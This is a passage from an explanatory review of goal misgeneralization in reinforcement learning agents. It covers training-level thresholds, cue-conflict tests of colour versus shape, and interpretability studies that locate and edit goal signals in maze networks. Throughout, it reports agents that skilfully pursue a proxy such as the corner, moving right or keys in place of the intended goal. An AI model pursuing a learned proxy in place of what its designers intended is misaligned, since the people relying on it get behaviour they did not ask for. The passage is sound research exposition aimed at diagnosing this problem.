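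Another failure in the game is hard to assign to one category. The game displays the keys in the agent's inventory as icons in the top right corner of the image. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these icons while a chest remained unopened.

Part of this is a perceptual error, since the agent treated a display as an object in the maze. Large numbers of icons were probably rare in training, when the agent had plenty of chests to use its keys on. But the perceptual error does not explain why the agent went after the icons. An agent whose goal was to open chests would already have had the keys it needed, and could have gone to the remaining chest even if it mistook the icons for more keys. The error affected behaviour so much because the agent's proxy goal was to collect keys, so a test for only one kind of failure would miss part of the explanation.

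### How many exceptions it takes

The simplest remedy is to include training levels in which the proxy fails. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in up to 20% of levels. Moving it in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced how often agents reached the end without it. The rate appears to fall to about a third of its earlier value, though this is a rough reading of a plot printed without exact numbers. Larger shares reduced it further. Deaths and stalls appear to have become more common as the share rose, so the extra variety may have made the agents somewhat less skilled.

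The share of informative levels was probably below 2%. A policy that only moves right collects many moved coins by accident, and loses reward only when it misses one. If it misses a little under half of them, as the simple program of Armstrong and colleagues did, the two policies would have earned different rewards on only about 1% of the training levels.

Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner of the maze and increased the region's size from 1, where the cheese is always in the corner itself, to 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

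One possible reason is that location remained useful even with the larger regions. An agent can head for the top right part of the maze and look for the cheese once it gets there, which works well in training as long as the region covers only part of the maze. A wider region penalises an agent for going to the exact corner, but not for starting in that direction.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues give a more general reason why a few exceptions may not be enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal.

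Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale the total reward in each level to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each of the others. Its average loss $L$, compared with the best possible policy, therefore satisfies

$$L \le (1-\alpha) \cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha$$

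In practice, training does not find the exact best policy, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average loss is at most $\varepsilon$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of those policies pursues the proxy perfectly. Now suppose a share $\beta$ of later levels is distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy in each of them can lose more than $C$. The same policy can then lose more than $\beta C$ on average. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 1$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy within 1% of the maximum in training could lose more than half of that maximum afterwards.

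The theorem shows that training could end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on inductive biases, which the theorem leaves out. To see what happens in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simple grid versions of similar games and varied $\alpha$ from 0.001% to 10%. They also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

With standard training, agents kept going to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. The threshold was also about 10% in Keys and Chests. In a third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, 1% was enough.

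At 1%, the corner and the dish both met the two necessary conditions, since each predicted where the cheese was very well in training and poorly at test. Yet only the agents trained with the corner misgeneralized. This supports the claim that the conditions are not sufficient, and suggests that the corner was an easier proxy for these networks to learn than the dish. It also means that the 2% figure from CoinRun is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that 2% prevented the failure, but the original claim was only that it greatly improved generalization.

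The change from one goal to another also seems gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in 122 levels that had the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels reached the cheese from a larger share of those positions. An agent can evidently go to the cheese when it is in one part of a maze and to the corner when it is elsewhere, so describing the agent as having a single goal may obscure where it fails.

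Shah and colleagues found a similar intermediate result in Monster Gridworld, a game in which an agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it from monsters but earn nothing. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was usually right. When they tested it on 200-step episodes, it continued to collect shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples, though less consistently than an agent that always preferred shields would have.

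This agent had the information it needed to learn the intended goal, since in training it was rewarded for eating apples and never for shields. But it had spent too little time without monsters for a preference for shields to reduce its reward much. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did encounter situations without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

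## Measuring preference and competence separately

An agent's score depends on where it goes and how well it gets there. Researchers have to measure these separately to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill, using levels where the intended goal and the suspected proxy require different behaviour. An agent's preference here means the object or place it heads for more often, whether or not it has desires.

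### The procedure

The basic tool is a cue-conflict test, which separates two features that always occurred together in training and records which one the agent follows. The experiments on coins, cheese and coloured objects suggest this procedure:

1. Separate the cues. Put each feature on its own object or in its own place, make the two equally visible and equally easy to reach, and vary their positions between levels.
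2. Record which one the agent reaches first. Count the episodes in which it reaches neither as a separate outcome.
3. Measure competence on its own scale, such as the number of steps the agent takes to reach either object. Compare the result with the agent's performance in familiar levels and with random play.
4. Estimate the incidental contact rate and correct the preference for it.
5. Remove or swap objects to rule out other explanations of the choice.

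The separate count in step 2 matters because a ratio of two outcomes leaves out any third outcome. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* keeps such a count, but the standard cue-conflict test for image classifiers does not. That test uses pictures with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a keyboard with the texture of an elephant, and reports the share of shape answers among those that match either the shape or the texture.

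Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a classifier that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same 80% preference for shape as one that identifies 80% of shapes and 20% of textures. Likewise, an agent that reached a gem in 8 out of 100 levels, a line in 2 and nothing in the other 90 would have an 80% preference for gems.

Leaving out the third outcome can also change the apparent preference. In tests by Kim and colleagues, classifiers that could give any answer named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, on average. When the same networks were limited to a preselected list of answers for the same pictures, the figures were 20% and 30%. By those averages, shape answers rose from 16% to 40% of the answers that named either shape or texture.

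For step 3, it helps to score the agent on both the suspected proxy and the intended goal. Before calling a failure goal misgeneralization, Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked that their agents still earned high reward where the two goals agreed and would have scored well on the proxy where the goals conflicted. Some of their test levels were impossible to solve, so they took the best attainable score from agents trained only on levels where the goals conflicted.

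The CoinRun wall that the agent could pass through is an example of step 5. The agent went through the wall each of the 114 times it got there, which counts against the idea that it was trying to reach the wall.

The table shows how to read the main patterns.

| What the agent reaches | Speed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the intended object | As in training | The agent follows the intended cue, at least in this pairing |
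| Mostly the proxy object | As in training | Goal misgeneralization |
| Both about equally | As in training | No preference between these two objects |
| Both about equally, or neither | Close to random play | Capability failure |
| Mostly one object | Slower than in training | Unclear until the researchers test each object alone |

"Mostly" means more often than accidental contact would explain. If the agent regains its skill when researchers remove the irrelevant feature they added or changed, the capability failure is probably a perceptual distractor failure.

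### Colour or shape

Tests of this kind are older than the term "goal misgeneralization". *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) adapted one from research on how children learn words. The agent moved around a simulated room and earned reward for bumping into the object that matched a one-word instruction. It learned to match a made-up word such as "dax" with a black pencil, and never saw black objects or pencils in any other context. The test gave it the same word and a choice between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork.

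An agent that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words tended to choose by colour, as did one that had learned only colour words. An agent that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words tended to choose by shape. Hill and colleagues suggested that the agent trained equally on both may have favoured colour because the image supplies it directly, whereas the agent has to work out shape from the arrangement of pixels.

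The reported result was a single average, with +10 for a choice by shape and −10 for a choice by colour. An average near zero could come from an even split between the two choices or from an agent that rarely reached either object, so this measure alone does not separate preference from competence.

Langosco and colleagues asked a similar question with the maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Both objects were placed at random, so position did not favour either.

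The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it was competent in most levels and generally followed colour.

Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on what the designer wanted. Training rewarded an object that was both yellow and a line, and the test contained no such object. Langosco and colleagues therefore said that the agent misgeneralized if the designer meant it to collect lines.

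The exclusion they describe is also one-sided. In some mazes the gem may block the way to the red line, so an agent heading for the line would have to touch the gem first. These mazes would raise the gem's share unless the researchers excluded them too, and they don't mention doing so.

### When one object is harder to see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more serious problem, which is that the game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, each square becomes a rectangle with sides of two or three pixels.

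In a sample of 100 randomly chosen levels, the line had disappeared from the agent's image in about half, but the gem had disappeared in only about 20%. Objects that remained visible covered one to four coloured pixels. The objects also differed in ways unrelated to the question. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

A simple calculation shows how much this difference in visibility could matter. Suppose an agent has no preference. If it can see only one object, it goes to that one, and otherwise it reaches each object first equally often. It would reach the gem first in

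$$0.5 + \frac{0.8 - 0.5}{2} = 0.65$$

of the levels. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. On these assumptions, missing lines alone would not produce a figure of 89%. But the calculation treats every visible object as equally visible, and the gem may have been easier to detect even when both objects were in the image.

For this reason, Ramanauskas and Şimşek considered the original evidence for a colour preference relatively weak. They also noted that an agent whose goal is often out of view during training might learn both to approach the line and to follow a search rule, such as keeping to the left-hand wall.

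Image classifiers have the same problem. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that every model it tested relied more on shape when the texture in the background was less prominent. A measured preference therefore depends partly on the test images, so researchers should check that an agent can detect both objects before they interpret its choice.

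### A simpler maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a version of the maze without these differences. Their maze is always five squares by five, so neither shape disappears when the image shrinks. They redrew the line and the gem in the same eight pure colours. They also removed dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. In their version, a test episode ends when the agent reaches either object.

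Training one agent in this maze takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, which allowed the study to train more than 1,000 agents and test them on more than 10 million episodes. The study's first agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, so the original result did not depend on missing lines.

The measure of competence is average episode length. A trained agent takes about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random takes about 96. Success rate would be a poor measure because even the random agent usually reaches an object before the episode times out.

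The average number of steps can still be misleading. An agent that finishes most levels in 4 steps and gets stuck in the rest could average 200 steps, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this. A fairly short average also does not prove that an agent detected anything, because an agent can do fairly well in such a small maze just by searching efficiently. When both objects were invisible, some agents took 38 steps, which is $(96-38)/(96-4)$, or about 63%, of the way from random movement to full skill.

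To measure preference, Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded which object each agent reached first in 1,000 levels it had not been trained on. To find the incidental contact rate, they put a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze, much as Langosco and colleagues had done with an invisible coin. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that always heads for one object would therefore reach it first only about 80% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference.

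### Correcting for accidental contact

The same baseline can correct figures below 80%. Let $q$ be the share of episodes in which the agent heads for the gem, $c$ the incidental contact rate, and $p$ the share in which it reaches the gem first. The agent reaches the gem first if it heads for the gem and avoids the line, or if it heads for the line and touches the gem by accident. This gives

$$p = q(1-c) + (1-q)c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{p-c}{1-2c}$$

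Here is an illustration with an invented result. If an agent reaches the gem first in 62% of episodes and the incidental contact rate is 20% for either object, then

$$q = \frac{0.62-0.20}{0.60} = 0.70$$

The agent headed for the gem in 70% of episodes. The raw figure understates the preference because accidental contact pulls the result towards 50%.

The correction is valid only if the agent heads for one of the two objects in every episode and always reaches one of them. Accidental contact must also be equally common in both directions, and the rate measured with an invisible object must apply to a visible one, even though the agent might approach or avoid an object it can see.

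The estimated true share is sensitive to the baseline contact rate. With a contact rate of 10%, the same 62% would imply a true share of 65%, and with a rate of 30% it would imply 80%. The correction also increases sampling error. Over 1,000 levels, the standard error of the observed 62% is about 1.5 percentage points, which becomes about 2.6 points after the division by 0.60. With 102 levels, the corrected standard error would be about 8 points.

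Researchers also have to measure the baseline in the maze they are testing. Applying the 20% rate to the 89% found by Langosco and colleagues would give a true share of 115%, which is impossible. That team usually used mazes larger than five by five squares and had already excluded some of the unavoidable contacts.

An impossible result can still be informative if the baseline comes from the right maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained some agents to reach a red line, then had them choose between a red line and a blue or green one. Some chose the red line more than 80% of the time, so they must have touched the other line less often than an agent would by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have perceived the blue and green lines as walls.

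### A preference for a colour channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek next trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in mazes with textured backgrounds. Only the random seed differed between runs. The seed determined both the network's initial weights and the training levels, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem and remained competent. Several were just as competent but had no preference. These results alone would have suggested that the agents follow colour.

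They then tested the same agents with a green line instead of a red one. Many preferred the line to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. Most remained competent, so different seeds had produced agents that skilfully pursued different objects. Much of this variation had not appeared in the test with the red line.

Some agents lost competence when the line was blue, even though the gem was still in the maze and only the line's colour had changed. This looks like a distractor failure, and removing the line would be a good check. If an agent then went straight to the gem, the blue line must have been disrupting it. If it still wandered, it probably had trouble detecting the gem or had no tendency to approach it.

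Ramanauskas and Şimşek's proposed explanation starts with how the agent receives colour. Its image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. A pure yellow line has the highest value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue one. An agent can therefore learn to find the line through any channel in which it stands out from the background, and the reward does not favour one over another.

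If an agent relies on the green channel, a green line looks the same as the yellow line from training, and a red line does not appear at all. The agent would then seem to prefer shape when tested with a green line and colour when tested with a red one, even though it used the same detector both times.

The textured backgrounds contain unequal amounts of red, green and blue, which might explain why the red and green lines gave such different results. To check, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds, and most of the difference disappeared. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. Only the agents that preferred red lost some competence, possibly because of the colours of the walls or the mouse.

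If the channel explanation is right, an agent that prefers green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line, because both appear in the green channel. This relationship appeared in a linear regression across the 100 agents, where channel preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem over the red line (R² = 0.56).

That is good evidence that the channel matters, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected a stronger relationship. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, but preferred the red line to the gem. They suggest this agent had learned something about shape as well as colour.

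Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. The line appears only in the red channel, so the agents could only use that channel to find it. They expected no goal misgeneralization, but when they tested the agents with a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

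In the red channel, the yellow line is identical to the training line. The agents that avoided the yellow line must have been responding to its green component, which the training line lacked. An agent can evidently respond to a channel it never needed to find the goal.

### One detector, two diagnoses

The table shows what an agent would detect on a black background if it relied entirely on one channel. This assumption is an idealisation, since many of the agents seem to have used more than one.

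| Objects in the maze | Agent that uses only red | Agent that uses only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Both, with the line as it looked in training | Gem only |
| Green line and yellow gem | Gem only | Both, with the line as it looked in training |
| Red line and green line | Red line only | Green line only |
| Red line and blue line | Red line only | Neither |
| Green line and blue line | Neither | Green line only |

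Given a red line and a yellow gem, the agent that uses only green should reach the gem in about 4 steps and show a stable preference for it of about 80%, because the red line is effectively invisible to the agent. Given a red line and a blue line, the agent has nothing to aim for, so its episodes should be much longer and its choices roughly even. The same detector would produce both results, but a researcher who ran only the first test would diagnose a preference for colour over shape, and one who ran only the second would diagnose a capability failure.

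Some real agents behaved much like this. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White appears in all three color channels, so there were more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and recorded its preference and competence for each pair.

One agent strongly preferred blue lines but failed when it had to choose between a red line and a green one, as it would if it relied on the blue channel. Another preferred blue lines just as strongly but did not fail with red and green, so a strong preference in one test does not predict competence in another. A third strongly preferred purple lines, which combine red and blue, but did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

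Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. One case is too few to estimate precisely how often training would produce such an agent, but it shows that testing a few seeds can miss one.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found these agents by searching a large set of results, which will also turn up patterns that arose by chance. One agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan. But its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed the cycle to chance. The white-gem agent is more convincing because its preference was strong and its competence was intact.

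These findings come from a very small maze, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that it may be too uniform for agents to learn anything that generalizes meaningfully. They expect more complex agents that work from images to show real preferences between colour and shape.

Testing an ignored object on its own would help show why the agent ignores it. If an agent passes a red line to reach a gem, but goes straight to the line when the gem is absent, it can detect the line and prefers the gem. If it wanders when only the line is present, it may be unable to detect the line, or it may detect it but have no tendency to approach it. Its path and step count could be the same in both cases.

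## Looking inside the network: was the object unseen or unvalued?

When an agent's behaviour does not show whether it detected an object, researchers can look at what its network computes while the object is in view.

Jacob Hilton, the first author of OpenAI's 2020 CoinRun study, asked how to tell whether a moved coin was unseen or unvalued. In ordinary levels, a coin raises the critic's estimate of success. If a moved coin no longer does, the early layers may be responding to it less, making the coin feature less active. Alternatively, the feature may be as active as before but have less effect in the later layers. Hilton expected a mixture of the two. The failure is one of perception to the extent that the network doesn't detect the coin, and closer to a wrong goal to the extent that it detects the coin but the later layers don't use that information.

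### Separating detection from value

Let $h$ be the output of the layer that contains the coin feature, $c$ the direction in that output that corresponds to coins (scaled to length 1), and $V(h)$ the critic's estimate. The coin feature's contribution to the estimate is roughly

$$(c \cdot h) \times (c \cdot \nabla_h V)$$

The term $c \cdot h$ measures how active the feature is, which depends on the early layers. The term $c \cdot \nabla_h V$ measures how much the estimate rises for each unit of activity, which depends on the later layers. An attribution method that reports only the product cannot show which term has fallen. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

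| Case | Activity | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in its usual place | 2.0 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Moved coin, mostly unseen | 0.4 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Moved coin, mostly unvalued | 2.0 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Moved coin, some of each | 1.0 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The direction $c$ has to come from ordinary levels and stay fixed. Langosco's team instead used levels with moved coins both to choose the most important directions and to measure their contributions. Hilton pointed out that if a coin direction contributed less on those levels, it might not be chosen at all, and would then seem to have vanished.

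Researchers could test this more directly by setting the coin feature at a moved coin's position to its usual strength from an ordinary level. This would avoid the formula, which holds only for small changes. If the estimate rose, the later layers would still be responding to coins there, and the problem would be weak detection. If the estimate stayed the same, the later layers would not be responding to coins in that position. Researchers could use the same edit to test the actor by measuring whether the probability of moving towards the coin rose.

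### What the critic responds to

Langosco and colleagues compared their critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The images from the end of the level are the most informative. Halfway through, a coin might barely raise the critic's value estimate, which is already high because the agent almost always finished its training levels. But an agent that reaches the end and finds no coin gets no reward for being there, so a critic that tracked the coin should have given a much lower estimate.

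These are averages, so they could hide a small effect or opposing effects that cancel out. They also don't resolve Hilton's question, because the estimate would be equally flat whether the early layers failed to detect the coin or the later layers didn't use that information.

Before that comparison, the team had applied OpenAI's tools to OpenAI's own network, which also runs past moved coins. In levels with moved coins, the analysis no longer found one clear coin feature. It found several features whose example images contained coins, some alongside buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none seemed to detect coins regardless of their surroundings. The network could be recognising coins partly by what is around them, which would favour the perceptual explanation, but the team considered the results somewhat inconclusive.

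Hilton noted that the test levels differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. OpenAI had trained the network on the original CoinRun, but the test levels came from a later version without the squares that show the agent's speed. OpenAI had published networks for both versions, so researchers could repeat the analysis with only the coin moved.

He also warned that the example images can mislead. The tools illustrate a feature with the images that activate it most, so a feature that gives coins only a small weight may still have coins in most of its examples. OpenAI's buzzsaw feature had buzzsaws in all of its examples, but it often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw on them.

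### A wall the agent can walk through

Even a complete account of the critic would not reveal the actor's goal, because the actor does not use the critic's estimate to choose an action. The estimate matters only in training, where it helps determine whether an action turned out better than expected. The basic calculation is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the action, $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_{t+1})$ are the estimates before and after it, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.999 per step. PPO combines several of these terms. A positive result makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Once training stops, nothing brings the actor and the critic back into agreement.

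Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic disagreed in a test where the agent could pass through the end wall. The actor always went through it, but in a typical episode the critic's value estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. An actor with the same proxy as the critic would have stayed at the wall or come back to it. They concluded that the actor's proxy was to move right, the critic's was to be at the wall, and neither had the goal of reaching the coin.

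Nothing in training required the actor and the critic to agree, because the wall was solid and an agent that kept moving right always ended up beside it. The two share their convolutional layers, but each has its own final layers and can use the same features differently. Had training continued with the new wall, the actor would have moved the agent into positions with lower value estimates and no reward. This would have made $\delta_t$ negative and the actor less likely to go through the wall.

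This result is less certain for the critic than for the actor. No training image showed the agent beyond the end wall, so the critic's lower value estimate there might come from a perceptual error in an unfamiliar scene. Either way, the critic's estimates poorly predict what this actor will do. Langosco and colleagues add that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

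### What attribution maps leave out

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps of how sensitive the critic's estimate was to each pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They could not easily tell whether an object raised or lowered the estimate, since buzzsaws, which kill the agent, sometimes appeared to raise it. They therefore used only the size of the effect, and concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin, though the coin might matter somewhat too.

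That caution was unusual, at least by the standards of earlier papers. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed 46 claims about reinforcement learning agents that relied on attribution maps, which it calls saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. The map might show that the diver's pixels affected the output, but it could not show whether the network represented the diver as an enemy.

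Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the game. In Breakout, the agent hits a ball at a wall of bricks, and maps often highlight a gap that it has opened there. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways to test a popular explanation, that the agent has learned to aim at such gaps. If it had, the highlighting should have followed the gap. Instead it became weaker when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right, so it depended heavily on location.

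The second test used Amidar, a game in which the agent must travel along every passage while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the agent's own character. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. Across the four changes, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the map ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and it was statistically significant for only one.

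Changing the displayed score does not change how the game works, so the lost reward looks like a perceptual distractor failure. The map correctly suggested that the display affected the network, but it didn't show which changes would reduce reward, or by how much.

In the third test, the researchers checked their impression that enemies stood out more on the maps when they were close to the agent. They found no substantial relationship, either in measurements over 1,000 frames or when they moved the enemies nearer or further away.

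Some of these maps are made by blurring or covering part of an image. This can produce a picture that the game would never generate, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to normal play. Others, including the CoinRun maps, measure sensitivity to tiny changes in the existing image, so they do not show what the agent would do if the object were absent or somewhere else. The same is true of the Pong maps published by Delfosse and colleagues, which gave no sign that the agent depended on its opponent's paddle.

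Interventions give stronger evidence because researchers change one thing and record what the agent does next, which can prove an explanation wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and experiments to test them. Their own experiments changed the game, but researchers can also intervene inside the network, as they must to answer Hilton's question.

### Cheese that the network detects but does not always pursue

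In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) intervened in one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Its training mazes had the cheese at a random place in the top right five-by-five region. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right corner.

The researchers began with about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a point they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model correctly predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time from the cheese's distance to the corner and its distance to the decision square, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these three distances was large.

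The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because only the number of steps affects how long it takes to reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit, though they were more confident about the effect of steps. The behaviour fits both explanations, since distant cheese might be harder for the network to detect or might have less influence on the action.

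A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. The researchers inspected these grids and found 11 channels that track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, positive numbers appear at the cheese's position and move when it moves.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to influence the agent mainly through the position of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they also carry other information.

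The effect was weaker when averaged over every square in 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. Swapping 11 other channels chosen at random changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. These averages can hide a large change at the few squares where the agent has a real choice, so the decision-square test is probably more relevant.

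### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues then set a single number in channel 55 to +5.5, leaving the layer's other 32,767 numbers alone. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they used the probability that the agent takes the direct path to a target, adjusted for the length of the path:

$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

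Here $t$ is the number of steps and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct action at step $i$. In 13 by 13 mazes, $P$ averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are typical probabilities per step, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Putting real cheese at the target worked even better, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese.

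This experiment bears directly on Hilton's question, although the researchers did not design it for that purpose. The edit gives the signal the same strength wherever the target is, so how well the early layers detect cheese cannot explain differences between targets. Yet the agent was harder to redirect to places further from its usual path to the top right corner. At least part of the failure must therefore happen after detection, because either the later layers give the same signal less influence in some places or something else outweighs it there.

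Another experiment points the same way. For a given maze, the researchers recorded the layer's output with and without the cheese while the agent was at its starting square, and took the difference:

$$v = h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{no cheese}}$$

They then added $\alpha v$ to the layer's output as the agent moved through the maze. Subtracting the difference ($\alpha = -1$) made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it ($\alpha = +1$) did not change that likelihood. If the agent had been missing the cheese because it detected it only weakly, a stronger cheese signal should have helped.

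The subtraction seems mainly to hide the cheese rather than remove the goal of reaching it. At the starting square, it hides the cheese by construction, because $h_{\text{cheese}} - v = h_{\text{no cheese}}$. Elsewhere in the maze, the agent often behaved as it did when the researchers removed the cheese from the image, though in a few mazes it did not. A difference calculated in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first. If the subtraction caused a general loss of interest in cheese, the cheese's position would not matter.

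The corner seems to have its own signal. Mini and colleagues calculated a similar difference between a maze and a copy with a path to a higher point in the top right. Adding it drew the agent more strongly towards the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. Adding the corner signal while subtracting the cheese signal produced both effects. This supports their view that the network pursues several goals and that the situation determines which one prevails.

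Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as representations of a goal. Taken alone, channel 55 looks more like a detector. It may only encode where the cheese is, in which case changing it misinforms the agent without changing what it pursues. The tendency to approach the cheese depends on what the later layers do with the channel's output. Even so, if the agent ignores cheese that its detectors have registered, its failure is not simply one of perception.

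### From detection to action

It is less clear what the later layers do. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a course project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer by comparing mazes that differed by a single wall, which changed the direction of the path to the cheese. Channel 121 was highly active when the agent had to go up to reach the cheese and much less active otherwise.

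When this channel was highly active in mazes like those used for training, the cheese was almost certainly up from the agent. When the cheese was outside its usual region, the channel often indicated the way to the corner instead, and the agent still went up about 95% of the time. A matching channel for "right" behaved similarly. When it was highly active at the decision square in unfamiliar mazes, the cheese was to the right in only about a third of cases.

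The project then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% before the change. This shows that the channel affects behaviour, but is weak evidence that the channel contains the wrong goal. An agent rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right corner, so weakening any tendency to go up might help, whatever caused that tendency.

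Together, the two studies suggest that the network has located the cheese by the time it reaches its middle layers, but that its last convolutional layer often indicates the way to the corner instead. This is an inference from separate experiments. A stronger test would track both signals in the same mazes and compare the mazes where the agent reaches the cheese with those where it does not.

The result also doesn't settle whether the coin was unseen or unvalued. During the maze network's training, the cheese moved around within a small region, so learning to detect it was useful. The CoinRun network didn't need to detect the coin, which was always at the end wall. The maze networks trained with the cheese confined to a one-by-one or two-by-two region may be a closer comparison. Mini and colleagues report that these networks did not pursue cheese outside the top right corner region at all.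 This leaves open whether they could detect it there, which is the same question Hilton asked about the coin.

### Goals and plans in other networks

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of analysis to networks that plan. It describes how a network with memory plans in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Knowing how a network forms a plan could help show where a wrong destination enters it. By contrast, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, without examining the network's internal activity.

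*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to study agents built on language models. Probes are simple models trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. They recovered the agent's position, the goal's location and several planned moves, which the study compared with what the agent did. Before the agent reasoned about its next move, its activity contained longer plans and more information about its surroundings. Afterwards, the activity was more focused on the next action. A researcher who probes at only one of these points could therefore underestimate what the agent has detected or planned.

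Comparing the goal location that a probe recovers from the network with where the agent goes can also help separate the two failures. If the probe recovers the wrong location and the agent goes there, the fault is probably in perception. If the probe recovers the right location and the agent competently goes elsewhere, a wrong goal is more likely. But a probe can recover information that the network never uses, so researchers would still have to edit the encoded location and check whether the agent changes course.

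## Formal definitions and the cases on which they disagree

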